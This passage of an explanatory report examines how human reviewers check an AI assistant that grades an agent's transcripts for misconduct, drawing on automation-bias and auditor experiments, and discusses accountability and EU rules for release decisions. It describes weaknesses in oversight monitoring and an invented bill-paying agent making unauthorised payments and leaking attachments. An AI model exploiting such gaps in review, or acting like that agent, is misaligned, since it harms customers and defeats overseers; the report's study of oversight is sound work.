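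Not every study finds harm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes written by doctors who received a chatbot's material with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic. It doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious error, because that analysis did not test how they responded to one.

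### When review makes the result worse

A person who checks an assistant can also overrule it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

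The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate at two different tasks. People alone were 81 percent accurate at identifying birds, and the combination reached 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate, and the combination reached 69 percent, below the AI's 73. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

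Most of those experiments predate today's language models, but newer medical trials fit the pattern. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised study, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, physicians working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

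A small example shows why. Suppose a reviewer overturns 30 percent of an assistant's wrong verdicts and 5 percent of its right ones. These are the results for 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts:

| Assistant's accuracy | Wrong verdicts before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 82% |
| 99% | 100 | 30 | 495 | 94.35% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows. Review removes a tenth of the weaker assistant's errors but raises the stronger assistant's from 100 to 565, because there are so many correct verdicts to overturn by mistake. Review reduces total errors only if the assistant is less than about 85.7 percent accurate, the point at which 0.30 × (1 − accuracy) equals 0.05 × accuracy.

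A second person could settle the 525 disagreements in the lower row, but would have to be right about more than 94 percent of them just to restore the original 99 percent. Disagreements therefore need careful work from someone with access to all the evidence, because a quick second opinion could easily leave the result worse than no review.

A developer may still have good reason to keep human review after an assistant reaches 99 percent accuracy, because accuracy weights all errors equally and some errors in a safety test are more serious than others. If the 495 added errors are harmless sessions that the reviewer marked as suspicious, checking them would take about 41 hours at five minutes each. The 30 corrections might include a leak of medical letters. A reviewer should therefore be free to add a flag on suspicion alone, but should need specific evidence to remove one.

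### What makes errors easier to miss

Workload is the most familiar cause of automation bias. The students were steering while they watched the gauges, and early researchers thought of the bias as a problem of divided attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that also found it in people with only one task, such as reading scans, so giving reviewers only one task is not enough to prevent it. They also argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload should not count as automation bias, which rightly puts the responsibility on whoever set the workload.

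The rarity of errors probably matters too, but these experiments provide little evidence about it because errors were common in them. The advice was wrong in 12 percent of events in the flight task, 25 percent of questions in Recchia's studies, 30 percent of the later mammograms, and half of the cases for the physicians who received altered advice. A reviewer who checks 60 verdicts a day from an assistant that is 99 percent accurate would meet about three errors a week. With so little practice at finding errors, the reviewer may well miss a larger share of them than the participants did.

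Fluent explanations may not help reviewers catch an assistant's errors, and they can lead reviewers to accept more of them. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Adding GPT-4o's written explanations to its predictions made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and their accuracy did not improve. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more of a model's answers as correct, including wrong ones, when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Explanations from an older kind of AI also gave reviewers little help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians who saw systematically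 biased predictions were 61.7 percent accurate without explanations and 63.9 percent accurate with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

By contrast, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test more accurately when they saw a model's explanations than when they saw only its answers. The model was 60 percent accurate. People reached 72.5 percent with its explanations and 48.5 percent with only its answers, but even with the explanations they corrected fewer than half of its errors.

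The results plausibly differed because some explanations were easier to check than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. A reader can test an argument about a logic puzzle line by line but can test little in a story about why a student will fail. An assistant's explanation is therefore much more useful if it points to the message in which the customer refused a payment than if it describes the agent's probable intentions.

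Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that senior trainees were much less easily swayed. But Jovchevski and colleagues report that a 1998 study of pilots found more omission errors among the experienced ones. Perhaps people become more willing to disagree with a machine as they get better at the task, but check it less after years of finding it reliable. If so, a safety team shouldn't assume that the person who has used the assistant longest is the best at catching its errors.

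Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In a follow-up to the flight task, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were held accountable.

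When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Still, it suggests that adding a signature box to a form will change little if the reviewer regards the assistant's verdict as someone else's responsibility.

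A manager can judge a reviewer on process (what evidence the reviewer examined) or on outcome (whether the answer was right). *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on accountability, asks which produces better judgements. Safety teams have a practical reason to emphasise process, because they may never learn whether a model meant to deceive. Rewarding outcomes also achieved little in Recchia's second study. Some participants could earn 15 dollars for each correct answer, but doing research still made them more confident in wrong answers.

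### Review steps and the evidence for them

The easiest measures have a poor record. In a second flight experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some students to verify every instruction from the aid, and added the word "Verify" to the instructions shown to some of them. Neither measure made a measurable difference, nor did adding a second crew member who shared responsibility for monitoring. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but left omission errors unchanged. A developer should give its reviewers this training, which takes little time, but should not rely on a second reviewer or an on-screen reminder.

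A more elaborate warning worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. People had also inserted the errors, and other models may spot these more easily than mistakes that models share, so a red light is a better reason to check a case more closely than a green light is to check it less.

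The other steps change how the reviewer works, starting with having reviewers record their own view before they see the assistant's. According to *AI Watchdog*, making people commit to an answer or withholding information from them has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in single decisions. But three measures of this general kind failed with 373 participants who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and Recchia's participants all gave an estimate first and still moved towards the model's wrong answers. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people also answered before they read a model's analysis. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent after they read it, and 59 percent of the time their confidence did not change. The experiment compared people's answers with their own earlier ones,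 so it can't show whether answering first helped.

In an encouraging variation used in peer review, a person finishes a judgement before a model comments on it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews for a machine learning conference. Of the reviewers who received automated feedback, 27 percent revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which reviews had been revised found the revised ones more informative.

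For the bill-paying agent, staff could mix the 60 flagged sessions with 60 unflagged ones and hide the labels. Reading all 120 would take about ten hours. If they read only flagged sessions, they would know before reading each one that the assistant had flagged it.

When reviewers use the assistant's work, they should see the evidence before its conclusion. They could see the customer's request, the payment and the bank record, enter their own judgement, and only then see what the assistant concluded. The support for this step is mostly indirect, and comes from the experiments on committing to a judgement first and from the finding that explanations help when they make checking easier.

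For hard cases, the assistant can also present the best argument for each answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, where half of the model's answers were wrong, this brought the share of answers that people accepted closest to the share that were correct. Recchia's team found that it made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. People who saw both arguments were also less confident in the model, which was usually right, so their stated probabilities were less accurate overall.

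Asking the assistant how to check its own answer did not help participants in Recchia's second study. Half of them also received a list of research questions that the model had written, and they did no better than the rest. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was right, and were no more sceptical when it was wrong. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions were likely to be useful. Until someone shows that newer models do better, a person who knows the task should write the checklist.

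The next step is to plant errors in the work that reviewers check. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a machine learning conference where only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. A safety team can test its reviewers as it tests its evaluator, by planting cases with wrong verdicts, including false alarms and sessions with misconduct that are marked as passed by the assistant. Reviewers should know that the team plants cases, but not which ones, and the team must remove those cases before it counts the results.

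If a reviewer overturns 15 of 50 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate probably lies between 19 and 44 percent. The team also needs to count how many correct verdicts the reviewer overturns, because without both rates it can't tell whether review is improving the results. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but none of these experiments tested that.

Limiting volume has the weakest experimental support of the five steps, since none of these experiments compared different limits, but arithmetic still supports it. If a transcript takes five minutes to read, a reviewer can read at most 96 in an eight-hour day. If a log shows 300 approvals in that time, the reviewer averaged at most 96 seconds on each and can't have read most of them properly. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) notes that the radiologists in Dratsch's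 experiment spent less time on each image as the session went on. They may have become more efficient, but a team that sees the same pattern should check whether its reviewers are also missing more planted errors. If there are too many transcripts, it is better to read a random sample properly and report its size.

Requiring a written reason has stronger support. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving a research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, for example by citing invented references. In the main comparison of 129 students, those who only had to choose accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions, while those who had to justify each decision accepted 41 percent. The second group also accepted 86 percent of the sound suggestions, compared with 81 percent in the first, so having to give reasons did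 not make them reject more good advice.

The students had to give reasons for accepting suggestions as well as for rejecting them. A rule that requires reasons only for disagreement, like the one at the US housing department, makes agreement the easy choice. But many of the students' reasons were superficial, and they still accepted two in five flawed suggestions. A safety team should therefore ask for a quotation from the transcript in each reason, since a reviewer can write "I agree with the assistant" without reading the transcript. Reviewers should also write the reason while the transcript is open. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots describing their decisions afterwards often "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared.

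## What experiments with financial auditors show about relying on tools

The experiments in aviation and medicine showed how often people follow a machine's wrong advice. Accounting researchers have studied the opposite mistake, in which an auditor gives good advice less weight because it came from a machine. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In a safety assessment, it could lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct flag from the assistant.

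### What auditors and safety reviewers have in common

Auditors learn to doubt what a company tells them, but the company pays their fee. Safety reviewers are in a similar position. Some are employed by the developer whose models they review, and outside evaluators need the developer's permission to access an unreleased model. Auditors and safety reviewers also both work to deadlines set by others and must give opinions they may later need to defend.

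Financial auditors and AI safety reviewers also both judge estimates that nobody can check against a known answer. A bank has to estimate how much of the money it has lent will never be repaid, and experts disagree about the best method. Whether a model's misalignment risk is "low" or "very low" is a similar question. In each case, the organisation that made the estimate knows the details better than the reviewer and would prefer one answer.

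Auditors differ from AI safety reviewers in two ways that weaken the comparison. Auditors have detailed standards and a regulator that inspects their work, which may help them resist a client, while safety reviewers mostly lack both. Safety reviewers also know far more about AI, so they may react differently to advice from a model.

### An AI system's warning about a bank

The best-known experiment appears in *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that Benjamin Commerford and three colleagues published in revised form in 2022. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms. They had about four years' experience on average, and only 4 percent had worked with an AI system on an audit.

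Each participant played the lead auditor of a fictional bank. Evidence from the audit firm suggested that the bank had set aside too little for bad loans, which would overstate its earnings by $28 million. The firm and the bank disagreed about the value of the property securing the loans. The firm had consulted three price indices, while the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values. The bank's managers were confident in their method and didn't want to change the figure. Participants then recommended an adjustment.

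Some participants received evidence from the audit firm's own valuation specialists, and the rest received identical evidence from the firm's AI system, Amadeus. The instructions described both sources as reasonably accurate and approved by the firm. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In one version, its loan officers and analysts used their own judgement and a variety of methods. In the other, the bank applied monthly market data uniformly, which looked more rigorous but left managers just as free to choose favourable inputs.

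These were the average adjustments that participants proposed:

| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Bank relied on staff judgement | Bank applied market data uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.13 million | $19.81 million |
| AI system | $19.94 million | $11.20 million |

When the bank's process looked structured, auditors who had heard from the AI system proposed $8.6 million less than those who had heard the same thing from people. The reported standard errors imply a range of about $4 million to $13 million for that gap. The source made no significant difference when the process looked loose.

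The auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when the bank's process was structured, whether the contradicting evidence came from the AI system or the specialists. But this higher opinion led to smaller adjustments only when the contradicting evidence came from the AI system. The auditors also worried more about the system's expertise than about the specialists', and thought the bank's managers would be harder to convince with the system's evidence. Controlling for each of these doubts did not remove the effect.

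Two features of the analysis weaken the result. Commerford and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. They also dropped 29 people who had misremembered where the firm's evidence came from or how the bank had made its estimate. These included 12 of the 47 people in the group with the AI system and the structured process, but only 3 of the 50 in the group with human specialists and the loose process. Removing people after they have read the materials can make groups differ in ways that random assignment should prevent. When all 199 people were included, structure no longer significantly strengthened the aversion (p = 0.16). This effect is therefore less certain than the tendency to give the AI system less weight. *Trusting the Algorithm*, a student thesis, adds modest support for that tendency, as it also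 found smaller adjustments when the evidence came from AI.

The case had no correct figure, so $11.20 million could not be called an error the way a missed diagnosis can. An auditor who had never used such a system might reasonably want evidence that it works, but it is harder to justify letting that doubt depend on how tidy the bank's paperwork looked.

A development team could benefit from this habit unintentionally. Suppose the engineers who built the bill-paying agent answer the assistant's 60 flags with a table that sorts every payment under one of four permission rules. The table could be consistent and still wrong, because the engineers chose the rules. A reviewer might drop an objection from the assistant that they would have stood by if a colleague had raised it.

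The way a firm describes its tool can matter too. In later research by Jenny Ulla and Commerford, experienced auditors assessed the value of a patent, and people with business training estimated one. According to Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025), both groups relied more on an algorithm that learned from new information than on a static one, especially when the value was highly uncertain. The research compared two algorithms, so it doesn't contradict the finding that auditors prefer people. The result is slightly worrying for a safety team, because an assistant's last validation goes out of date as the assistant changes, and reviewers may trust it most on the questions where they are least able to notice this.

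### Advice that threatens the reviewer's own expertise

Auditors may also discount AI because it makes them feel less competent. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that the team published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*. The team asked highly experienced auditors to rank their professional skills, and most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom.

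Some auditors then wrote about their strongest skill and others about their weakest. Next, they assessed a discount rate, the figure that converts a company's expected future income into a value today. The company's managers had proposed an aggressive rate, and a valuation specialist pointed this out. The specialist was always a person with the same qualifications and conclusion, and only the specialist's reliance on AI varied.

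Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave the specialist's advice less weight, and rated the specialist as less competent, when the advice relied heavily on AI. This difference disappeared among auditors who had written about their strongest skill. Discounting the advice made auditors less sceptical of the managers' aggressive estimate, and they accepted more of it.

The second experiment added a group that wrote about the journey to work, which gave the researchers a neutral exercise to compare with the other two, according to Moone's *Study* (2026), an article from the University of Illinois. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-supported advice more weight than the neutral group did. The researchers suggest that many auditors feel inadequate about AI before anyone reminds them of it. Their 2025 working paper, *Coping with changing skill requirements*,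 likewise reports that auditors who had not done the self-affirmation exercise thought less of specialists who relied more on AI.

The participants worked on paper and in person, at audit firms and training events in the Netherlands, which prevented distractions. But the specialist was right in every version, so the experiments can't show whether self-affirmation helped auditors judge advice or only made them more willing to accept it. If it only made them more willing, it would do harm whenever the advice was wrong. A developer that wants to try the exercise on its reviewers should first test it with some incorrect verdicts from the assistant.

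This explanation probably applies less to machine learning researchers, whose strongest skills include AI. It could apply to a biologist or former weapons inspector whom a developer hires to judge dangerous capabilities, and who now has to read a model's opinion on them.

### Tools that take over the work

Older studies often found that auditors relied too much on their software. *AI Use in Auditing* (Seethamraju and Hecimovic, 2025) reviews one in which inexperienced users found more weaknesses in a company's controls when they had to explore on their own than when they relied on a system. In another, junior auditors who used software that prescribed their steps felt they were better auditors because the work had become easy. Several studies in the review found that novices relied on such systems more than experts did.

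Seethamraju and Hecimovic also interviewed 14 people, mostly partners, managers and specialists at large audit firms. The firms limited AI tools to narrow tasks, trained their staff and generally left the tools optional, but audit managers who chose not to use a tool had to explain why. This requirement encourages the firm to improve the tool, but it also makes using the tool easier than declining it. The interviews are better evidence of what the firms intend than of what auditors do on a busy audit.

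One experiment suggests that technology does not always make people careless. In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance* (Pearson, 2025), accounting students stood in for inexperienced auditors and either worked alone, shared the work with a colleague, or shared it with a technological tool. Those who shared it with a colleague did significantly worse than either of the other groups and were less engaged in the work. This fits the flight experiment in which a second crew member did not reduce errors. It is a reason for a safety team to give each transcript to one named reviewer, even if others will see it later.

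Using a tool might also harm an auditor's later work on tasks done without it. Holmstrom and Peters propose to test this in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* They argue from self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated when they feel in control, competent and connected to others. If a model does the analysis, an auditor decides less, learns less from practice and talks to fewer colleagues. They predict that the auditor will then care less about the work in general and show worse judgment on the next task.

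The registered report proposal sets out hypotheses and methods but contains no results. It describes two planned experiments with about 120 auditors each. In both, participants would either review a bank's loan losses themselves or have ChatGPT do most of the work, and both tasks would take about the same time. In the first experiment, the auditors would then answer questions about their motivation.

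In the second task, they would examine a different client's estimate, which contained planted problems. Some problems would be obvious from a single document, while auditors would have to connect several facts to find the others. The software would record how long each person spent on each piece of information. Before this task, half of the participants would rank reasons for finding their work interesting, and the rest would rank something irrelevant. If lost motivation is the cause, ranking reasons for finding their work interesting should help most among those who had used ChatGPT.

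The project seems to have produced no published results. None appear among the selected publications on Peters's profile at the University of Wisconsin–Madison or in Iowa State University's *Ivy Profile* of Holmstrom, which lists a separate 2024 paper on auditors' reliance on AI. Such lists are incomplete, so the experiments may be under way. The proposal also resembles those that the PCAOB and a leading accounting journal invited in 2024, for which researchers run their study only after the journal provisionally accepts the design.

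The prediction is plausible but not an established finding, and the evidence is mixed. Holmstrom and Peters cite research in which auditors with more interest in their work considered more of the relevant evidence. But they also cite a 2022 study that found better and cheaper audits at firms that invested in AI, and Pearson found no sign that sharing work with a tool lowered performance on that work. Holmstrom and Peters's own design might also not detect a moderate effect. With 30 people in each group, a two-group comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation.

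If the prediction is right, safety teams would have trouble noticing, because a reviewer could do well at catching planted errors in the morning's assisted transcripts and then read an incident report carelessly in the afternoon. Holmstrom and Peters suggest that firms could make their systems more humanlike if auditors feel isolated. Pearson's result is a reason for caution, since the students put in less effort when they thought of the other party as a colleague.

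### Which mistake a release deadline encourages

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments could detect two different mistakes, and the same person could make both. The AI advice in the bank and discount-rate cases was sound, so an auditor could go wrong only by giving it too little weight. The mammography experiment could show harmful reliance only in cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

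The work or conflict that advice would create for the reviewer probably matters as well. An auditor who accepted Amadeus's evidence had to tell a confident client that its earnings were too high, whereas one who accepts a clean result from a tool can finish work earlier. But unwelcome news alone does not explain the bank experiment, because auditors largely supported the human specialists who gave the same bad news. Perhaps doubts about a machine give people a respectable reason to avoid an argument they would otherwise feel obliged to have. None of these experiments tested that directly.

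A safety reviewer shortly before a release is tempted both to over-rely on the assistant's passes and to dismiss its flags. Accepting a pass saves five minutes and keeps the release on schedule, while accepting a flag means an investigation, a discussion with the engineers and possibly a delay. Both errors would make the model under review look safer than it is. This seems the most likely pattern under pressure, though it is an inference from other professions.

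Reviewers can lose more cases of misconduct by wrongly dismissing flags than the assistant loses by missing them. Suppose 100 sessions contain misconduct, the assistant flags 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags. The team then confirms 72 cases. If the assistant flagged 95 sessions instead, the team would confirm only four more cases, while halving the wrongful dismissals would add nine. A developer that measures its assistant's errors but never rechecks dismissed flags could spend its money on the smaller problem. In the bill-paying case, rechecking would mean having someone else reread a sample of the 48 flags that staff did not confirm.

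In real cases, it is hard to tell whether people discounted advice because it came from a model. Anthropic appeared to do this when it published its August risk report without fully addressing Mythos 5's criticisms, but the company was short of time and might have treated a human critic the same way.

Developers may be less averse to findings made by AI than audit clients are. Goizueta Business School's *The Use of AI in Financial Reporting* describes research by Cassandra Estep in which how willing financial managers were to rely on AI-generated information in audit adjustments depended on whether their own company used AI. Engineers who use models all day would find it awkward to reject a finding because a model made it. But they have also seen models often be wrong, and Commerford and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

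A tool may even help people raise an unwelcome issue. In an experiment in *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me*, auditors were more likely to speak up about a problem when they used a generative AI chatbot, particularly if they worked remotely. A safety team could therefore let reviewers discuss a doubtful session with an assistant before they decide whether to report it, provided that the assistant does not dissuade them from reporting.

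The auditors in the bank experiment could treat the two sources differently only because they knew which was which. A safety team can therefore mix the assistant's flags with flags from people and remove the labels, so that reviewers have to judge each session on its content. Someone other than the reviewers should keep a record of each flag's source, because the team needs it to calculate the assistant's error rates.

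### An experiment with safety reviewers

The main limitation of these experiments is that none of the participants were AI safety staff. The experiments also all used invented cases or simplified tasks, and nobody lost a client or delayed a product. The auditors in the bank experiment read about an AI system but could not question it, and the case dates from before ChatGPT. Current models can produce long arguments for a finding, which might overcome aversion or make over-reliance worse.

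Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could recruit 60 reviewers from developers, outside evaluators and government institutes, and give each of them 48 transcripts of an agent's work. Experts would already have established that 24 contained misconduct and 24 did not. Each transcript would come with a verdict, which would be wrong for six transcripts of each kind. The researchers would tell each reviewer that half of the verdicts came from a model and half from a colleague. They would vary which verdicts got which label from one reviewer to the next, so that any difference in how reviewers treated the two groups came from the label. They would explain the deception afterwards. At five minutes per transcript, each reviewer would need four hours.

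Half of the reviewers would have a release date two days away and a product manager asking for progress. The other half would have no release date. Every flagged transcript would include the development team's explanation. Some explanations would be carefully structured and others loose, like the bank's two methods.

The software would record whether reviewers opened each transcript, how long they read it and what they decided. If they trusted the model too much, they would follow its wrong flags as readily as its wrong passes. If they were averse to it, they would overrule its correct flags and passes more often than a colleague's. If pressure had the effect that seems likely here, the group with a deadline would accept more wrong passes and dismiss more correct flags than the group without one.

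Sixty people would make 180 decisions about misconduct that the model had supposedly passed and another 180 about misconduct that a colleague had supposedly passed. This would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points, though that chance would be somewhat lower if each reviewer's decisions tend to resemble one another. A quarter of the verdicts would be wrong, which is probably far more than reviewers see in practice. Matching the real error rate would require many more transcripts or a study lasting several weeks.

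The researchers could test Holmstrom and Peters's prediction at the same time. A further 30 reviewers would read the same transcripts without any verdicts, and everyone would then review an incident report without help. The report would contain some obvious flaws and others that reviewers could find only by comparing two passages. A developer should not run the experiment on its own staff, who may guess which result their employer wants. An outside body could run it instead, and should publish its predictions and its rules for excluding participants before collecting data.

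## Making the decision: what an accountable person must do

The executive in the invented release case let 5,000 customers use the bill-paying agent, on condition that it asked before paying more than 50 dollars and could not forward attachments. The assistant had helped with almost every step before that decision but had not recommended an answer. If someone showed that the assistant would be right more often than the executive, the company would need a good reason not to ask for its recommendation.

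### Why a person decides

A person has to answer for the outcome. If the agent drains an account, the customer can sue the company and the board can dismiss the executive, whereas a model has nothing to lose. The risk of dismissal may also make the executive more careful, although experiments on accountability have had mixed results.

The company also owes the people it harms reasons they can challenge. Suppose a customer's medical letter reaches her former husband, and the company tells her it had considered such leaks very unlikely. She can reply that the company barely tested shared accounts, which undermines the decision if the executive relied on that assumption. But if a model made the decision, the company's explanation may not reflect how the model reached it, so her reply may be irrelevant.

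Accepting risk on someone else's behalf also takes authority, which accuracy doesn't provide. A surgeon with the best results in the country still needs the patient's permission to operate. The company is risking its customers' money and the privacy of people who never agreed to use the agent, such as the doctor who wrote the letter.

An executive has only part of this authority. The board appointed the executive and the customers accepted the terms of service, but the doctor did not agree to anything. The gap is much larger for the most capable models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", on the grounds that the risks were low and the work kept it in a position to do beneficial things. The company made this judgement on behalf of society, and it earns money if the answer is yes. It is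 better for a named person to make such a judgement than for a model to make it, but only a law or a public body could give the judgement much wider authority.

### What a worse judge costs

Suppose developers plan 100 dangerous releases, of which an assistant would recognise 90 and executives 80. Leaving the decision to executives then lets ten more dangerous models through. The people those models harm could hold someone responsible, but they would surely rather not have been harmed. This is a serious objection, and experiments in which people made a more accurate AI's results worse give it some support.

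A company can avoid most of this drawback by requiring both the executive's approval and the resolution of every serious flag from the assistant before a release. If their misses are independent, only 2 of the 100 dangerous models get through. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 8 get through, still fewer than with the assistant alone. This works only if the executive needs specific evidence, checked by someone else, to dismiss a flag. The rule also delays some safe releases. If the assistant and the executive each wrongly stop 10 percent of them, independently of each other, the company holds up 19 percent.

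The objection also depends on there being a correct release decision against which to measure accuracy, but whether customers should have to put up with unauthorised payments is a question of values. An assistant might predict customers' opinions better than the executive could, but predicting that customers would agree does not mean they have agreed.

In practice, nobody could show that the assistant was better at this decision. If it were right 95 percent of the time and the executive 85 percent, a comparison would need about 140 releases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At ten releases a year, that would take 14 years, and the company would have replaced the assistant many times by then. The company would also rarely learn whether a model it had held back would have done harm.

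None of this justifies reserving factual judgements for people. If tests on thousands of transcripts show that the assistant recognises missing permission better than staff do, its grades should normally stand. An emergency stop should not wait for a person either. If the agent starts emptying accounts, software should halt it at once and leave the executive to decide whether to restart it. If good evidence showed that human approval made releases more dangerous even with these protections, the case for it would be much weaker, because preventing deaths matters more than having a person sign off.

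### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. This requirement was originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 would not cover most decisions about AI safety. It could apply to a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include releasing the model or grading its test transcripts.

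Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to the decision whether to release a model, but it might apply if a developer's monitoring model closed a customer's account for suspected misuse and nobody reviewed the case.

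In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplied to lenders. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an executive who always follows the evaluator's risk score has left the decision to the evaluator, even if the executive signs the form.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, addresses the release decision much more directly. A developer that signs its safety chapter must determine whether the severe, large-scale risks from a model are acceptable before going ahead with it. It must also make specific executives responsible for managing those risks and a board committee or independent body responsible for overseeing them. Its report to the EU's AI Office must explain why the developer considers the risks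 acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what would invalidate its justification.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce these risks whether they sign or not. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the code and for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, under which it uses findings from outside evaluators in its launch decisions. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage. A few hundred wrong electricity payments would fall far below that threshold, so these rules would do little for the customers of the bill-paying agent.

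In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticise the AI Act for assuming, without giving evidence, that human oversight works, and for not clearly defining what oversight requires. They think the code doesn't define this either. The code can require a company to put an executive in charge, but it doesn't specify how much evidence the executive must read.

Financial auditing has a clearer rule about who answers for a conclusion. Under the PCAOB's standards, the engagement partner is responsible for the audit, however many people or tools helped. An independent reviewer must approve the audit opinion before the firm issues it, and the firm names the partner in a public filing. These rules don't apply to AI safety. The audit partner is a better model for an outside evaluator than for the executive, because the partner judges another company's claims. The executive is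 more like the chief executive of a listed American company, who must personally certify its financial reports.

### Who decides at the developers

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "ultimate determination" of how a new model changes the latest risk report. In early 2026, the company also held its first review before letting its own staff use a new model widely. It did so for Claude Mythos Preview because it feared damage to its internal systems.

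The review lasted 24 hours. Ten people each reading for eight of those hours, at five minutes per transcript, could have read 960 transcripts. Anthropic then made an early version available to staff on 24 February, and the company found some of the problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally. A decision about internal use therefore needs an accountable person as much as a public release does, and that person should preferably have more than a day to make it.

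In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work instead of releasing it generally. The company's safety framework had not required this restriction. It was one of Anthropic's most important safety decisions of the year, but the system card attributes it only to the company as a whole, so the public can't tell from the card who made it. Knowing who decided matters more as the company's assessments become more subjective, because readers can't reconstruct the decision from test scores.

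Someone must also be accountable for the terms of a release, including which safeguards apply and under what conditions they can be removed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes two products built on the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

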